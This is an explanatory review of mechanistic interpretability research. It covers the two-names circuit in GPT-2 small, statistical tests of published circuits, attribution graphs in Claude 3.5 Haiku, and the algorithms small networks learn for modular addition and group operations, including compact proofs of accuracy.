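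The results for ordinary models are more reassuring. In unmodified GPT-2 small and two Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on later neurons leaving their normal range. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B, where about 30% of successes on a subject-verb agreement task depended on abnormal activity. Liu and Chen had made that setting deliberately difficult by keeping the search away from the directions most likely to carry the real signal. The low figures for the older models support past patching results on GPT-2, though the test could have missed pathways that work through unusual combinations of normal values.

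## How much of a language model's behaviour do known circuits capture?

In 2022, Wang and colleagues worked out how attention heads in GPT-2 small pick the right one of two names to complete a sentence. When they ran this circuit without the model's other attention heads, it kept 87% of the full model's logit difference between the two names. They did not study the MLP layers. Attribution graphs, which Anthropic published in 2025, trace individual answers in much larger models and break the MLP layers down into features, but they don't explain why the attention heads attend where they do.

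### The two-names circuit

The circuit has 26 heads in seven classes, although Wang and colleagues give the number as 28 in the abstract on the conference website. On the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the heads work like this:

| Class | Heads | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the next word, "went" |
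| Induction heads | 4 | At the second "John", attend to "went" and signal where the first "John" was |
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first "John" and signal where it was |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | At the final "to", pick up these signals and turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | 3 | At "to", attend mostly to "Mary" and raise its logit |
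| Negative name mover heads | 2 | Also attend to "Mary", but lower its logit |
| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Do little until someone removes the name movers |

Some of these descriptions are better supported than others. To test the name movers, Wang and colleagues simulated what each one would output if it attended to a single name. That name was among the head's top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They did not investigate how the induction heads, which normally help a model continue a repeated pattern, supply a position here. They also only guess at why the model contains heads that work against the right answer. These heads may make its predictions less confident, which would help because training penalises confident mistakes heavily.

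The S-inhibition heads send two signals, one for the repeated name and one for its position. Wang and colleagues replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from prompts in which one or both signals were different. A simple formula roughly predicts the average result:

logit difference ≈ 2.31P + 0.99T

P is 1 if the position signal is the original one and −1 if it points to Mary's place in the sentence. T is 1 if the name signal is the original one, 0 if it carries a random name and −1 if it carries "Mary".

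| Position signal | Name signal | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 3.30 | 3.55 |
| Original | Random | 2.31 | 2.45 |
| Original | "Mary" | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| Mary's place | Original | −1.32 | −0.99 |
| Mary's place | Random | −2.31 | −1.96 |
| Mary's place | "Mary" | −3.30 | −3.16 |

The formula is a good small example of an idealised template. It assumes that the two signals' effects add up, which is slightly false, but its errors average about 0.3 and none is larger than 0.45. These figures are averages over many prompts, so the formula could be much further off on any single one.

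### What the 87% measures

The circuit's average logit difference is 3.10, compared with 3.56 for the full model. On an average prompt, the odds in favour of "Mary" are therefore about 22 to 1 in the circuit, down from about 35 to 1 in the full model.

The circuit's 26 heads make up 18% of the model's heads. The figure falls to 1.1% when Wang and colleagues count each head separately at each token position, because most heads matter at only one position. Neither figure includes the MLP layers, which they left running in all their experiments, so the 87% came from the 26 heads and every MLP layer together. In early tests, removing any one MLP layer other than the first did little harm, but removing all of them after the first left the model unable to do the task.

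A circuit can also score highly without including most of the mechanism. Wang and colleagues compared their circuit with a simpler one that left out the backup heads, the negative heads and the three heads that fitted their classes only loosely. The simpler circuit had 13 heads, and its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, an error of about 3%, compared with 13% for the larger circuit. The negative heads lower the logit difference, so including them can make a more accurate circuit score worse.

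When Wang and colleagues tested completeness by removing random sets of heads or whole classes of heads, the larger circuit did better than the 13-head circuit, which failed. But the most damaging sets they found produced gaps of up to 3.09 for the larger circuit, or 87% of the model's normal logit difference, and gaps of a similar size for the smaller one. These sets mixed heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues could not say what most of them had in common.

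I would therefore read the 87% as showing that these heads are enough for most of the preference when nothing else is disturbed.

### Self-repair

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, though they had expected the circuit to fail. Other heads had changed their behaviour in response, an effect researchers call self-repair.

Part of the recovery came from heads that had previously contributed little and now became the main source of the right answer. The negative heads also suppressed "Mary" less, and one of them began to promote it. Wang and colleagues labelled eight heads as backups because their effect after the removal exceeded 2%, a cut-off they describe as arbitrary. Only four of the eight behave much like ordinary name movers. Two attend equally to both names and copy both, and another mostly copies "John", the wrong answer. "Backup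 name mover" is therefore a label for heads that mattered in one experiment, and we shouldn't assume they all do the same job.

Nobody designed the model to repair itself. Wang and colleagues suspect, though they did not test this, that the cause is dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns not to rely too heavily on any of them.

Self-repair makes ablation results hard to interpret. Someone who only removed the name movers and saw a 5% drop would conclude that they barely matter, but path patching shows that they have some of the largest direct effects on the answer. Barez and colleagues think this kind of redundancy generally makes it hard to show that a circuit is strictly necessary or sufficient. They add that parts outside a circuit may handle unusual inputs or keep the model working when something goes wrong.

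### Tests of six circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the idea of a circuit into statistical tests, which they applied to six published examples. Two were in networks compiled from known code, so the right circuit was known in advance. One of these networks reverses a sequence and the other computes the proportion of "x" characters. The other four circuits came from trained transformers:

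- The induction circuit continues repeated patterns.
- The docstring circuit predicts the next variable name in the documentation of a Python function.
- The two-names circuit is the one described above.
- The greater-than circuit completes prompts like "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year.

The last two are in GPT-2 small, and the induction and docstring circuits are in smaller networks. Shi and colleagues used three strict tests:

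- Equivalence: on a random prompt, the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to get the higher score. Shi and colleagues allowed anything from 40% to 60%.
- Independence: after someone removes the circuit, the remaining network's scores should be statistically unrelated to the full model's.
- Minimality: removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing a connection that the researchers had added at random.

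| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled: reverse | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Compiled: proportion of "x" | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Two-names | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Two circuits passed the equivalence test, three passed independence and four passed minimality. None of the four circuits from trained networks passed all three tests, and the two from GPT-2 small failed all three.

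Some of these failures matter more than others. The equivalence test counts how often the circuit scores higher than the model, but not by how much. A circuit whose logit difference was 0.05 too low on every prompt would fail, while one that was 3 too high on half the prompts and 3 too low on the rest would pass. Most idealised templates would fail such a test even if they were very good, so I don't think failing it counts for much. Failing the independence test is more serious, because it means the rest of the network still contains information relevant to the task.

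In tests of minimality, Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the connections in the two-names circuit, and about half of those in the greater-than circuit, with little effect on faithfulness. Wang and colleagues found that every head in their two-names circuit mattered under some condition. These findings are compatible because Wang and colleagues could remove other heads before testing a given head, so a backup head counted as necessary. Shi and colleagues removed connections from an otherwise intact circuit, where losing a backup has little effect.

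Passing is also weak evidence for two of the three tests, equivalence and independence. A circuit passes these when the data don't show a difference, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests would miss a real difference.

Shi and colleagues also ran easier tests, which the circuits mostly passed. The two-names and greater-than circuits were more faithful than random circuits 90% as large as the whole model. For all four circuits from trained networks, removing the circuit did more damage than removing an equally large random set of connections from the rest of the network. Strangely, with resample ablation, removing either the two-names circuit or the greater-than circuit changed the model's behaviour more than removing the entire network did. They concluded that removing a circuit isn't enough on its own to judge its quality.

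### Is the two-names circuit a template?

By the three working criteria, a template should omit only what makes no difference to its contrast, fit many cases, and have errors that people can name and bound. For the question "Why 'Mary' rather than 'John'?", the two-names circuit does reasonably well in its choice of heads. Holding the other 118 heads at their averages reduces the logit difference by 13%, so they affect the size of Mary's lead but don't decide which name is ahead on an average prompt. The backup heads matter even less to an ordinary run, so a diagram without them could still answer that question well.

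The role of the MLP layers is unclear. Removing the later ones together destroys the behaviour, so researchers can't treat them as irrelevant without showing that they do the same thing whichever name is right. They might only keep the residual stream in a form that the heads can use, or they might carry information about the names, and the published experiments don't distinguish these possibilities. Wang and colleagues also left the attention patterns of the S-inhibition heads unexplained.

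The circuit's average error is known, but the scores Miller and colleagues later reported vary so widely between prompts that the average is a poor guide to the error on a particular sentence. Wang and colleagues built the circuit from 15 prompt templates and one model, so it may not fit other prompts or models. I would call it a partial template for what the attention heads do, within a sketch of the whole mechanism.

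Four years later, researchers mainly use the circuit to test methods and tools. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* returned to the task in May 2026 partly because GPT-2 small gets some of the prompts wrong, which an account of the average logit difference doesn't explain. The circuit is also so well known that AI models can describe it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 names the main groups of heads and some individual heads. The answer wrongly credits the discovery to Anthropic instead of researchers at Redwood Research and UC Berkeley. It also says the S-inhibition heads lower the logit of "John" directly, when they work by redirecting attention. An AI agent that appears to discover this circuit may therefore only be repeating a description it remembers, including any mistakes.

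### How attribution graphs work

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, introduced attribution graphs, which trace how a model gets from one prompt to one output token. The nodes are mostly features, not attention heads. To get them, Ameisen and colleagues trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the model's MLP layers. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one:

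a_ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc,ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = Σ W_dec,k→ℓ a_k, summing over layers k from 1 to ℓ

Here x_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, a_ℓ is the list of feature activations, and ŷ_ℓ is the transcoder's approximation of the MLP output. JumpReLU sets any activation below a threshold to zero. The transcoder is trained to match the real MLP outputs, with a penalty for using many features at once. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model Anthropic released in 2024, has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on a typical token.

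Replacing the MLP layers with the transcoder produces a replacement model, which is only a rough copy of the original. Ameisen and colleagues tested one for an 18-layer research model on prompts that the original completed correctly with less than 80% confidence. The replacement predicted the same next token half the time.

They therefore make a separate version for each prompt they want to study, called a local replacement model, with two changes:

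1. They add error nodes, which supply whatever the transcoder got wrong. If the real MLP output on this prompt is y and the features supply ŷ, the error node supplies y − ŷ.
2. They freeze the attention patterns at the values they had in the original model's run. They also freeze the factors that the model uses to rescale the residual stream.

The local replacement model now gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, because the error nodes correct any error the transcoder makes. The outputs would match however bad the transcoder was, so the match is no evidence that the features are right.

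Freezing makes one feature's effect on another equal to the first feature's activation times a fixed weight, and a feature's total input is the sum of these effects. Suppose a "Texas" feature gets an input of 6 from "Dallas" features, 1 from other features and 3 from error nodes. The graph accounts for 7 of the 10 units. The other 3 are unexplained because nothing in the graph leads into an error node.

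The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of connections, so Ameisen and colleagues keep only the nodes that most influence the output, directly or through other nodes. This pruning typically removes about nine tenths of the nodes. For a prompt that the model completes with the end of an acronym, the default setting keeps 55 nodes and a looser one keeps 236.

### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. One of their prompts is "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model might first work out that Dallas is in Texas, as a person would, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

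Lindsey and colleagues looked at text on which each feature was active, gave it a label, and grouped features with similar roles. The simplified graph has these routes:

- "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which activate features that promote the output "Austin".
- Features for the word "capital" activate "say a capital" features, which also promote "Austin".
- "Dallas" features promote "Austin" directly, without going through "Texas".

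The graph contains both the two-step route and the shortcut. Lindsey and colleagues checked the two-step route in the real model by suppressing groups of features. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but hardly changed the "say a capital" features, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, the model gave answers that weren't capitals.

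They then made a graph for the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found "California" features in the same role. When they suppressed "Texas" in the original prompt and activated "California", the model answered "Sacramento".

Philosophers call this kind of explanation contrastive. The "Texas" features help to explain why the model says "Austin" rather than "Sacramento". The "say a capital" features are active for both answers, so they don't help to explain that difference, but they are needed to explain why the model says "Austin" rather than something that isn't a capital.

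The swap is good evidence that the model can use a state as an intermediate step, but weaker evidence of how much that step normally contributes. Ameisen and colleagues say that they often have to push features well beyond their usual activations to change an answer, and a strong enough push could overwhelm a shortcut that contributes heavily to the answer in an ordinary run.

### How well do the graphs fit?

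Lindsey and colleagues report that attribution graphs gave them "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts" they tried. They say this is hard to quantify, and the figure depends on what they found satisfying. They also say that the published examples are successes, and that even these cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The figure therefore does not mean that the graphs explain a quarter of what the model does.

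Ameisen and colleagues give several more precise measures, mostly for the 18-layer model:

| What they measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Average error in imitating MLP outputs, 18-layer model | about 11.5% |
| The same, Claude 3.5 Haiku | 21.7% |
| Share of inputs to important nodes that don't come from error nodes, one example graph | 80% |
| Share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt, same graph | 61% |
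| Rank correlation between a feature's influence on another in the graph and the effect of ablating it, 20 prompts | 0.72 |

Ameisen and colleagues call the 80% figure a "completeness score", but they don't calculate it by removing parts from a circuit and a model and comparing the two. The 61% figure is lower because the unexplained share of the input grows with each step along a path. If 80% of the input is accounted for at each of two steps, only 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% traces back through both.

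Pruning reduces completeness further. In the acronym example, the completeness score falls from 0.87 with 236 nodes to 0.70 with 55 and 0.58 with 27. The diagrams in the papers are simpler still, and Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure how much of the behaviour they account for, because the diagrams leave out necessary but uninteresting parts.

The correlation of 0.72 is encouraging, but the experiments behind it are less independent of the graph than they look. When researchers change a feature, they hold the MLP outputs fixed over a range of layers and usually freeze attention too, which almost guarantees that the direct effect of one feature on the next will match the graph. The later effects, including the effect on the answer, are the real test of the graph. In their case studies, Ameisen and colleagues also typically tried several ranges of layers and used the one with the largest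 effect, which makes success more likely.

Ameisen and colleagues also ran a broader test, with worse results. They made the same change in the local replacement model and the original model, then compared the responses. One layer later, the responses pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction). The differences grew considerably over later layers, so the graphs are better evidence about short chains of features than about long ones.

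### What the graphs leave out

The most serious omission is how the model forms its attention patterns, which the graphs treat as fixed. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" led to this prediction, but not that the model attended to it because it came after "Aunt". Ameisen and colleagues had the same problem with a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traced the answer "B" back to the option labelled B without showing how the model identified 1945 as correct. They say this makes the graphs essentially useless in many cases.

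The two-names task would probably be another. The S-inhibition heads help the model choose "Mary" by changing where the name movers attend. A graph with frozen attention would show information flowing from "Mary" to the output, but not why it came from "Mary" rather than "John". Explaining that choice mainly requires explaining the attention patterns. The patterns may be irrelevant to why the model answers "Austin" rather than "Sacramento", if it attends to the same positions whichever city is in the prompt. Researchers could check by copying the attention patterns from the Oakland run into the Dallas run. If the answer stayed "Austin", an explanation of why the model chose it over "Sacramento" could leave the patterns unexplained.

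An error node that affects both prompts equally doesn't contribute to the contrast between them, but one that helps separate Dallas from Oakland is a gap in the explanation. You can't tell which kind it is from its size in a single graph. Some gaps are obvious. When Ameisen and colleagues studied a request for malicious software, written with scrambled spelling and capital letters, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. The researchers could see features related to refusing the request, but couldn't trace where these came from.

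Attribution graphs show only active features, but inactive features can matter too. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default when someone asks a question. Features for a familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, suppress them. Finding the suppressed features required comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin" and focusing on features that were active in at least one of the two. A graph of the Jordan prompt alone would have left out part of why the model answered.

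Leaving out the parts that researchers consider uninteresting is closer to harmless. When a model adds numbers, many features represent only that the text is about numbers, or promote numbers in general. These features help explain why the model gives a number rather than a word, but not why it gives that particular number.

A cross-layer transcoder can also misrepresent the original model in ways that are easy to identify. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a transcoder with separate features for each layer shows a seven-step chain in which "Copenhagen" features activate more "Copenhagen" features. The cross-layer version replaces the chain with first-layer features that act directly on later layers. This is easier to read, but it is false if the original model builds up the signal step by step. In that case, it would be a reasonable idealisation for explaining why the model outputs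 "Denmark" rather than "Croatia", but a bad one for predicting what happens if someone interrupts the chain halfway.

Attribution graphs only partly satisfy the working criteria. Researchers can identify many of the falsehoods in them and measure some, but the diagrams people actually read don't include a bound on their error. Each graph also describes only one prompt, whereas a template has to fit many.

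### Extensions and criticisms

Ameisen and colleagues tried to go beyond single prompts by studying the fixed weights between features. The difficulty is that two features can have a large weight between them and never be active together, in which case the weight does nothing. They dealt with this by scaling each weight by how often and how strongly the features are active together:

adjusted weight = weight × E[a_s a_t] / E[a_t]

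E is an average over many texts, and a_s and a_t are the activations of the source and target features. If the two features are never active together, the adjusted weight is zero. This adjustment made many connections easier to interpret, but it also removes any connection in which one feature always suppresses another, because the two are never active at the same time. These are the connections that matter for the "can't answer" features.

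Features can also be too specific to reuse. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. They work around this by grouping related features by hand, which makes it hard to tell whether two prompts share a mechanism or only a label.

This is close to a complaint that Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, make about several interpretability methods, including circuit analysis. They think researchers pay too little attention to whether explanations are simple and whether one explanation covers many observations. They measure the second quality, which they call co-explanation, by comparing the probability that an explanation gives to all the observations together with the product of the probabilities it gives to each one:

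co-explanation = log [ P(x₁, …, xₙ) / (P(x₁) × … × P(xₙ)) ]

An explanation that treats every observation separately scores log 1 = 0. A set of attribution graphs with nothing in common would therefore score zero, even if each graph were perfect. I think this is a fair criticism of the graphs as general theories of a model, but a less fair one of a graph meant to explain a single answer.

In *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026) object to simplifications such as features, circuits and graphs themselves, on the grounds that they bring in their makers' concepts, which readers may then mistake for the model's own. They contrast language models with a simple scoring rule in a clinic. A patient needs 2 points for a fast referral, and a raised level of troponin, a protein that indicates heart damage, adds exactly 1. Staff can see what would change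 the decision and check it.

The worry about labels is justified, since Ameisen and colleagues mislabelled features even in arithmetic, where they could later check every input. But a label isn't arbitrary if people can use it to make predictions that might fail. Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels and groups before measuring the effects of their interventions. The claim that activating the "California" features will make the model say "Sacramento" is a prediction about what would change the answer, like the one the clinic's staff can make. It is less dependable, because the researchers often have to adjust the strength of the intervention to get a result.

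Barez and colleagues are more concerned that interpretability papers often report carefully chosen examples but not how often the method failed. They recommend reporting the share of prompts on which a circuit has a meaningful effect. Anthropic's "about a quarter" is at least an informal attempt at a success rate. Barez and colleagues also point out that a circuit made of transcoder features needs a check that a circuit of attention heads doesn't, because the transcoder may be inaccurate.

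*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* builds circuits from the model's own neurons, so researchers don't have to check how well learned features imitate the model. An MLP layer's output is exactly the sum of its neurons' contributions and a constant, so the circuits need no error nodes to account for what an imitation misses. However, single neurons are usually harder to interpret than features.

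## Has any small network been explained completely?

Nobody has explained every detail of a trained network. The closest cases are single-layer networks that learned one arithmetic task, where the right answer follows an exact rule and a computer can check every possible input. Even in these cases, researchers who announced a full explanation had treated part of the network as a black box. Later work filled in some of these gaps and corrected parts of the first explanations.

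### Addition on a circle

Addition modulo p works like adding hours on a clock face with p hours, numbered from 0. If p is 7, then 3 + 5 = 1, because the count returns to 0 after 6. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. It has four attention heads and an MLP layer of 512 neurons. Given two numbers a and b, it produces a logit for each possible answer c.

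According to Nanda and colleagues, the network does the following:

1. It places a and b on a circle, so that a becomes the point (cos wa, sin wa). Here w = 2πk/p, and the whole number k, called the frequency, is how many times the numbers from 0 to p go around the circle.
2. It combines the two points into the point for a + b, using the identities cos w(a + b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb and sin w(a + b) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb.
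3. It scores each answer c by cos w(a + b − c), which equals cos w(a + b) cos wc + sin w(a + b) sin wc.
4. It does this for a few frequencies and adds up the scores.

The cosine takes care of the wrapping, since it has the same value after a full turn. For p = 7, a = 3 and b = 5, the scores are:

| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 only | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
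| k = 1 and k = 2 | 0.40 | 2 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 | −1.12 |

The right answer, 1, scores highest with one frequency, but its lead is much larger with two. The extra frequencies matter more when p is 113, because with a single frequency the best wrong answer would score 0.998, just below the right answer's score of 1. The trained network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52).

Nanda and colleagues fitted a weighted sum of these five cosines to all of the network's roughly 1.4 million logits, and it accounted for 95% of the variance. They also replaced or removed parts of the network and measured the loss, which is the average of −ln(probability of the right answer). A perfect network would have a loss of 0, and one that gave all 113 answers equal probability would have a loss of 4.73.

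| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace the logits with the fitted formula | 0.00000005 |
| Replace 433 of the neurons with simple formulas in sines and cosines | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the ten directions in the MLP activations that carry the cosines and sines of w(a + b) | 0.00000012 |
| Remove those ten directions and keep the rest | 5.27 |

This evidence is much stronger than any for a circuit in a language model. The formula also performs better than the network it describes, so whatever it leaves out must make the network slightly worse. The omitted 5% of the variance therefore doesn't help explain why the network outputs 1 rather than 2, but it fully explains why the loss is 0.00000024 rather than 0.00000005.

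The account also helps explain how the network came to work this way. Small networks trained on this task often "grok", meaning they memorise the training examples first and start to get new ones right only much later. Nanda and colleagues used the five frequencies to follow the circuit during training. It formed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the training data, while accuracy on new examples stayed low. Accuracy then rose suddenly as training removed what remained of the memorised answers.

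Nanda and colleagues showed what goes into the MLP layer and what comes out, but not how its neurons turn one into the other, although they wrote that they "fully reverse engineer the algorithm". Step 2 requires multiplication, but these neurons only add up their inputs and replace negative totals with zero (an operation called ReLU). The explanation therefore has a gap in the middle of the mechanism, which the standard set by Machamer and colleagues does not allow.

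### Clocks and pizzas

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, called this algorithm the clock and argued that some networks use a different one. They trained some transformers with ordinary attention and others with fixed attention, which always gave a and b equal weight. Fixed attention can't multiply, so it can only average the two points. The midpoint between them lies inside the circle, on a line through the centre whose direction depends on a + b. A network can therefore compute the answer from which thin slice of the disc contains the midpoint, so Zhong and colleagues called this algorithm the pizza.

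The distance of the midpoint from the centre depends on a − b, so the pizza's scores have an extra factor:

score = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos w(a + b − c)

With p = 7 and k = 1, the sums 4 + 4, 3 + 5 and 2 + 6 all equal 1 modulo 7. The clock gives the right answer a score of 1 each time, while the pizza gives it 1, 0.62 and 0.22. The pizza's score is low when a and b are nearly opposite each other on the circle, because their midpoint is then close to the centre, where all the slices meet.

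Zhong and colleagues used these differences to tell the algorithms apart. When they kept one circle at a time in a network with fixed attention, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in its logits and the clock formula about 75%. With its three main circles, this network got 91.4% of sums right, compared with 100% for the network with ordinary attention. So two networks can learn from the same data and give the same answers but compute them differently.

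Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, then worked out what the MLP layer does in pizza networks. Write s for the angle w(a + b)/2, which gives the direction of the midpoint. A neuron with phase φ responds roughly in proportion to ReLU[cos(s + φ)], and its connection to answer c has a weight roughly proportional to cos(wc + 2φ). If there were infinitely many neurons with evenly spaced phases, adding up their contributions would amount to taking an integral:

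∫ ReLU[cos(s + φ)] cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos w(a + b − c), for φ from −π to π

The right-hand side is the score the network needs, apart from the pizza's extra factor. The real layer has only 512 neurons, so it approximates the area under the curve with rectangles, one per neuron.

Yip and colleagues' account is a very good idealised template. It describes a layer with infinitely many neurons, which is false, but the resulting error is only 3% to 5% in the network they studied most closely. They trained 151 networks, and in 100 of them every neuron used the same main frequency for its input and output, as the account requires. Within those 100, the error was below 10% for 82% of the frequencies they checked.

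Explaining the MLP layer also exposed a mistake about the whole network. The clock formula fitted the full logits of Yip and colleagues' main pizza network better than the pizza formula did (an R² of 0.98 against 0.86, where 1 is a perfect fit). They traced this to a weaker signal in each neuron at twice the neuron's main frequency. The signal strengthens the right answer when a and b are nearly opposite, where the pizza algorithm is weak. Dismissing the signal as noise because it is small would have left out how the network handles its hardest sums.

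In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) question whether there were ever two algorithms. They downloaded the clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published and examined the inputs to its MLP neurons. For the neurons of a given frequency, more than 99% of the variance in these inputs lay in a flat disc, just as in the pizza network. The attention layer was apparently adding the two points, not multiplying them. After comparing hundreds of trained networks, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues concluded that the clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally.

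If they are right, Nanda and colleagues had an accurate formula for the logits, but their account of attention doing the multiplying was only a how-possibly model. The differences that Zhong and colleagues measured between the two networks' outputs still remain. Whether the networks run "the same algorithm" depends partly on how much detail counts as part of the algorithm.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, propose a more abstract description that covers all these cases, based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which shows how to recover a number from its remainders. For example, if a number between 0 and 90 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Similarly, the neurons of each frequency narrow the answer down to a set of candidates, and only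 the right answer is in all the sets. A prime such as 113 has no smaller factors except 1, so the network's sets are approximate, and neurons respond more strongly to some members than to others.

McCracken and colleagues call this an "algorithmic template" that the clock and the pizza carry out in different ways. They also use it to predict that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of p, and networks trained with a wide range of moduli fit this closely. The template covers more networks than any earlier account but gives less detail about each. McCracken and colleagues still don't know how many neurons each frequency needs, or why adding a layer or a trainable embedding makes networks switch from using nearly every available frequency to only a few. They find it telling that such questions are open for a task mathematicians have understood for centuries.

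### Compact proofs

An ablation experiment measures how well a simplified description performs on average. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, proposed the stricter test of using the description to prove that the network is accurate. Anyone can prove this for a small network without understanding it, by running it on every input, but the proof is very long. An explanation should make a shorter proof possible, because someone who knows how the network works doesn't have to check every case.

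A typical proof has three steps:

1. Use the explanation to build an idealised version of the network.
2. Show that on a given input the idealised version puts the right answer ahead of every other by at least some margin.
3. Show that the real network's logits can't differ from the idealised ones by enough to close that margin.

For example, suppose the right answer leads by 3 in the idealised network, and the differences between the two networks can change that lead by at most 2. Then the real network must also be right. If the differences could change the lead by 4, the proof would have to count that input as a possible failure, even if the real network gets it right. The proved accuracy is the share of inputs that pass. A false explanation leads to a weak guarantee, or a vacuous one of at least 0%, but it can't make the proved accuracy higher than the real accuracy.

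Gross and colleagues call this a "pessimal ablation" because the proof must assume that the unexplained parts of the network take the most damaging values possible.

They tried the method on 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP layer, which they had trained to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The head pays about 3.4 times as much attention to a number as to the next one down, then copies what it attends to. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 kinds of proof that used this explanation to different degrees. Three of them show the trade-off:

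| How the proof works | Arithmetic operations | Average proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the network on all 16.8 million inputs | about 140 trillion | 99.92% (exact) |
| Splits the network into separate paths and checks only inputs with at most three different numbers | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also uses the finding that attention rises steadily with the size of the number | about 2 million | 70.2% |

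The first simplification makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. The next makes it only 16 times shorter but lowers the guaranteed accuracy by another 25 points. Understanding the network can also raise the guaranteed accuracy without lengthening the proof. A version of the last proof that didn't use the fact that some quantities barely vary was about as long but guaranteed only 34.9%.

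The idealised network is a false description of the real one, and the drop in guaranteed accuracy directly measures the most error its inaccuracies could introduce. The guarantee holds for every input, not just on average, so it provides the kind of bound that the third working criterion for an idealised template requires. Ayonrinde and Jaburi favour this method because it rewards explanations that are both accurate and simple.

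A proof gives only an upper bound on the error, though, and the actual error may be far lower. For their account of the MLP layer, Yip and colleagues could prove only that the error was below 48% to 70%, depending on the frequency, while the actual error was 3% to 5%. They couldn't find a way to show, without too much computation, that rectangles that are too wide in one place compensate for ones that are too narrow nearby.

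Gross and colleagues had the same problem with attention. One pattern in the head's attention calculation is about 620 times as strong as the next, so treating it as the only pattern causes little error. But when they simplified each matrix separately, they had to assume that the small errors combined in the worst possible way, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that why such errors don't build up often has no short explanation. If so, some excellent idealisations will never have a good proof, and the problem will probably be worse in networks with many layers.

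### The dispute over group operations

Compact proofs have changed what researchers think about one set of networks that combine permutations, which are ways of rearranging a list. Five objects can be rearranged in 120 ways. Given two of these rearrangements, x and y, the network must output the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing one after the other. Mathematicians call a set of operations that combine in this way a group, and the numbers modulo p under addition are another example.

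Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, extended the account of modular addition to groups in general. A representation assigns a matrix to each element of a group, so that multiplying matrices matches combining elements. On their account, the network multiplies the matrices for x and y, then multiplies the result by the matrix that undoes a candidate answer z. If z is right, the product is the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace (the sum of the numbers on the diagonal). For addition modulo p, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2 cos w(a + b − c), which gives the scores Nanda and colleagues had found.

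*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) recreated the same setup and came to different conclusions. It explained the network using cosets, sets of rearrangements that share a property, such as moving the second object to fourth place. Each neuron's two inputs roughly cancel when the combined rearrangement belongs to a particular coset. Otherwise, the neuron can raise the scores of all the answers outside that coset. With enough neurons, only the right answer keeps a high score.

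Both groups could point to real patterns in the weights. Stander and colleagues also intervened on the network, and the results were consistent with their coset account. But Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, repeated the interventions on a network they knew couldn't work the way the coset account describes, and the interventions had effects in the same direction. The results were therefore only weak evidence for the coset account, although different results could have shown it was wrong.

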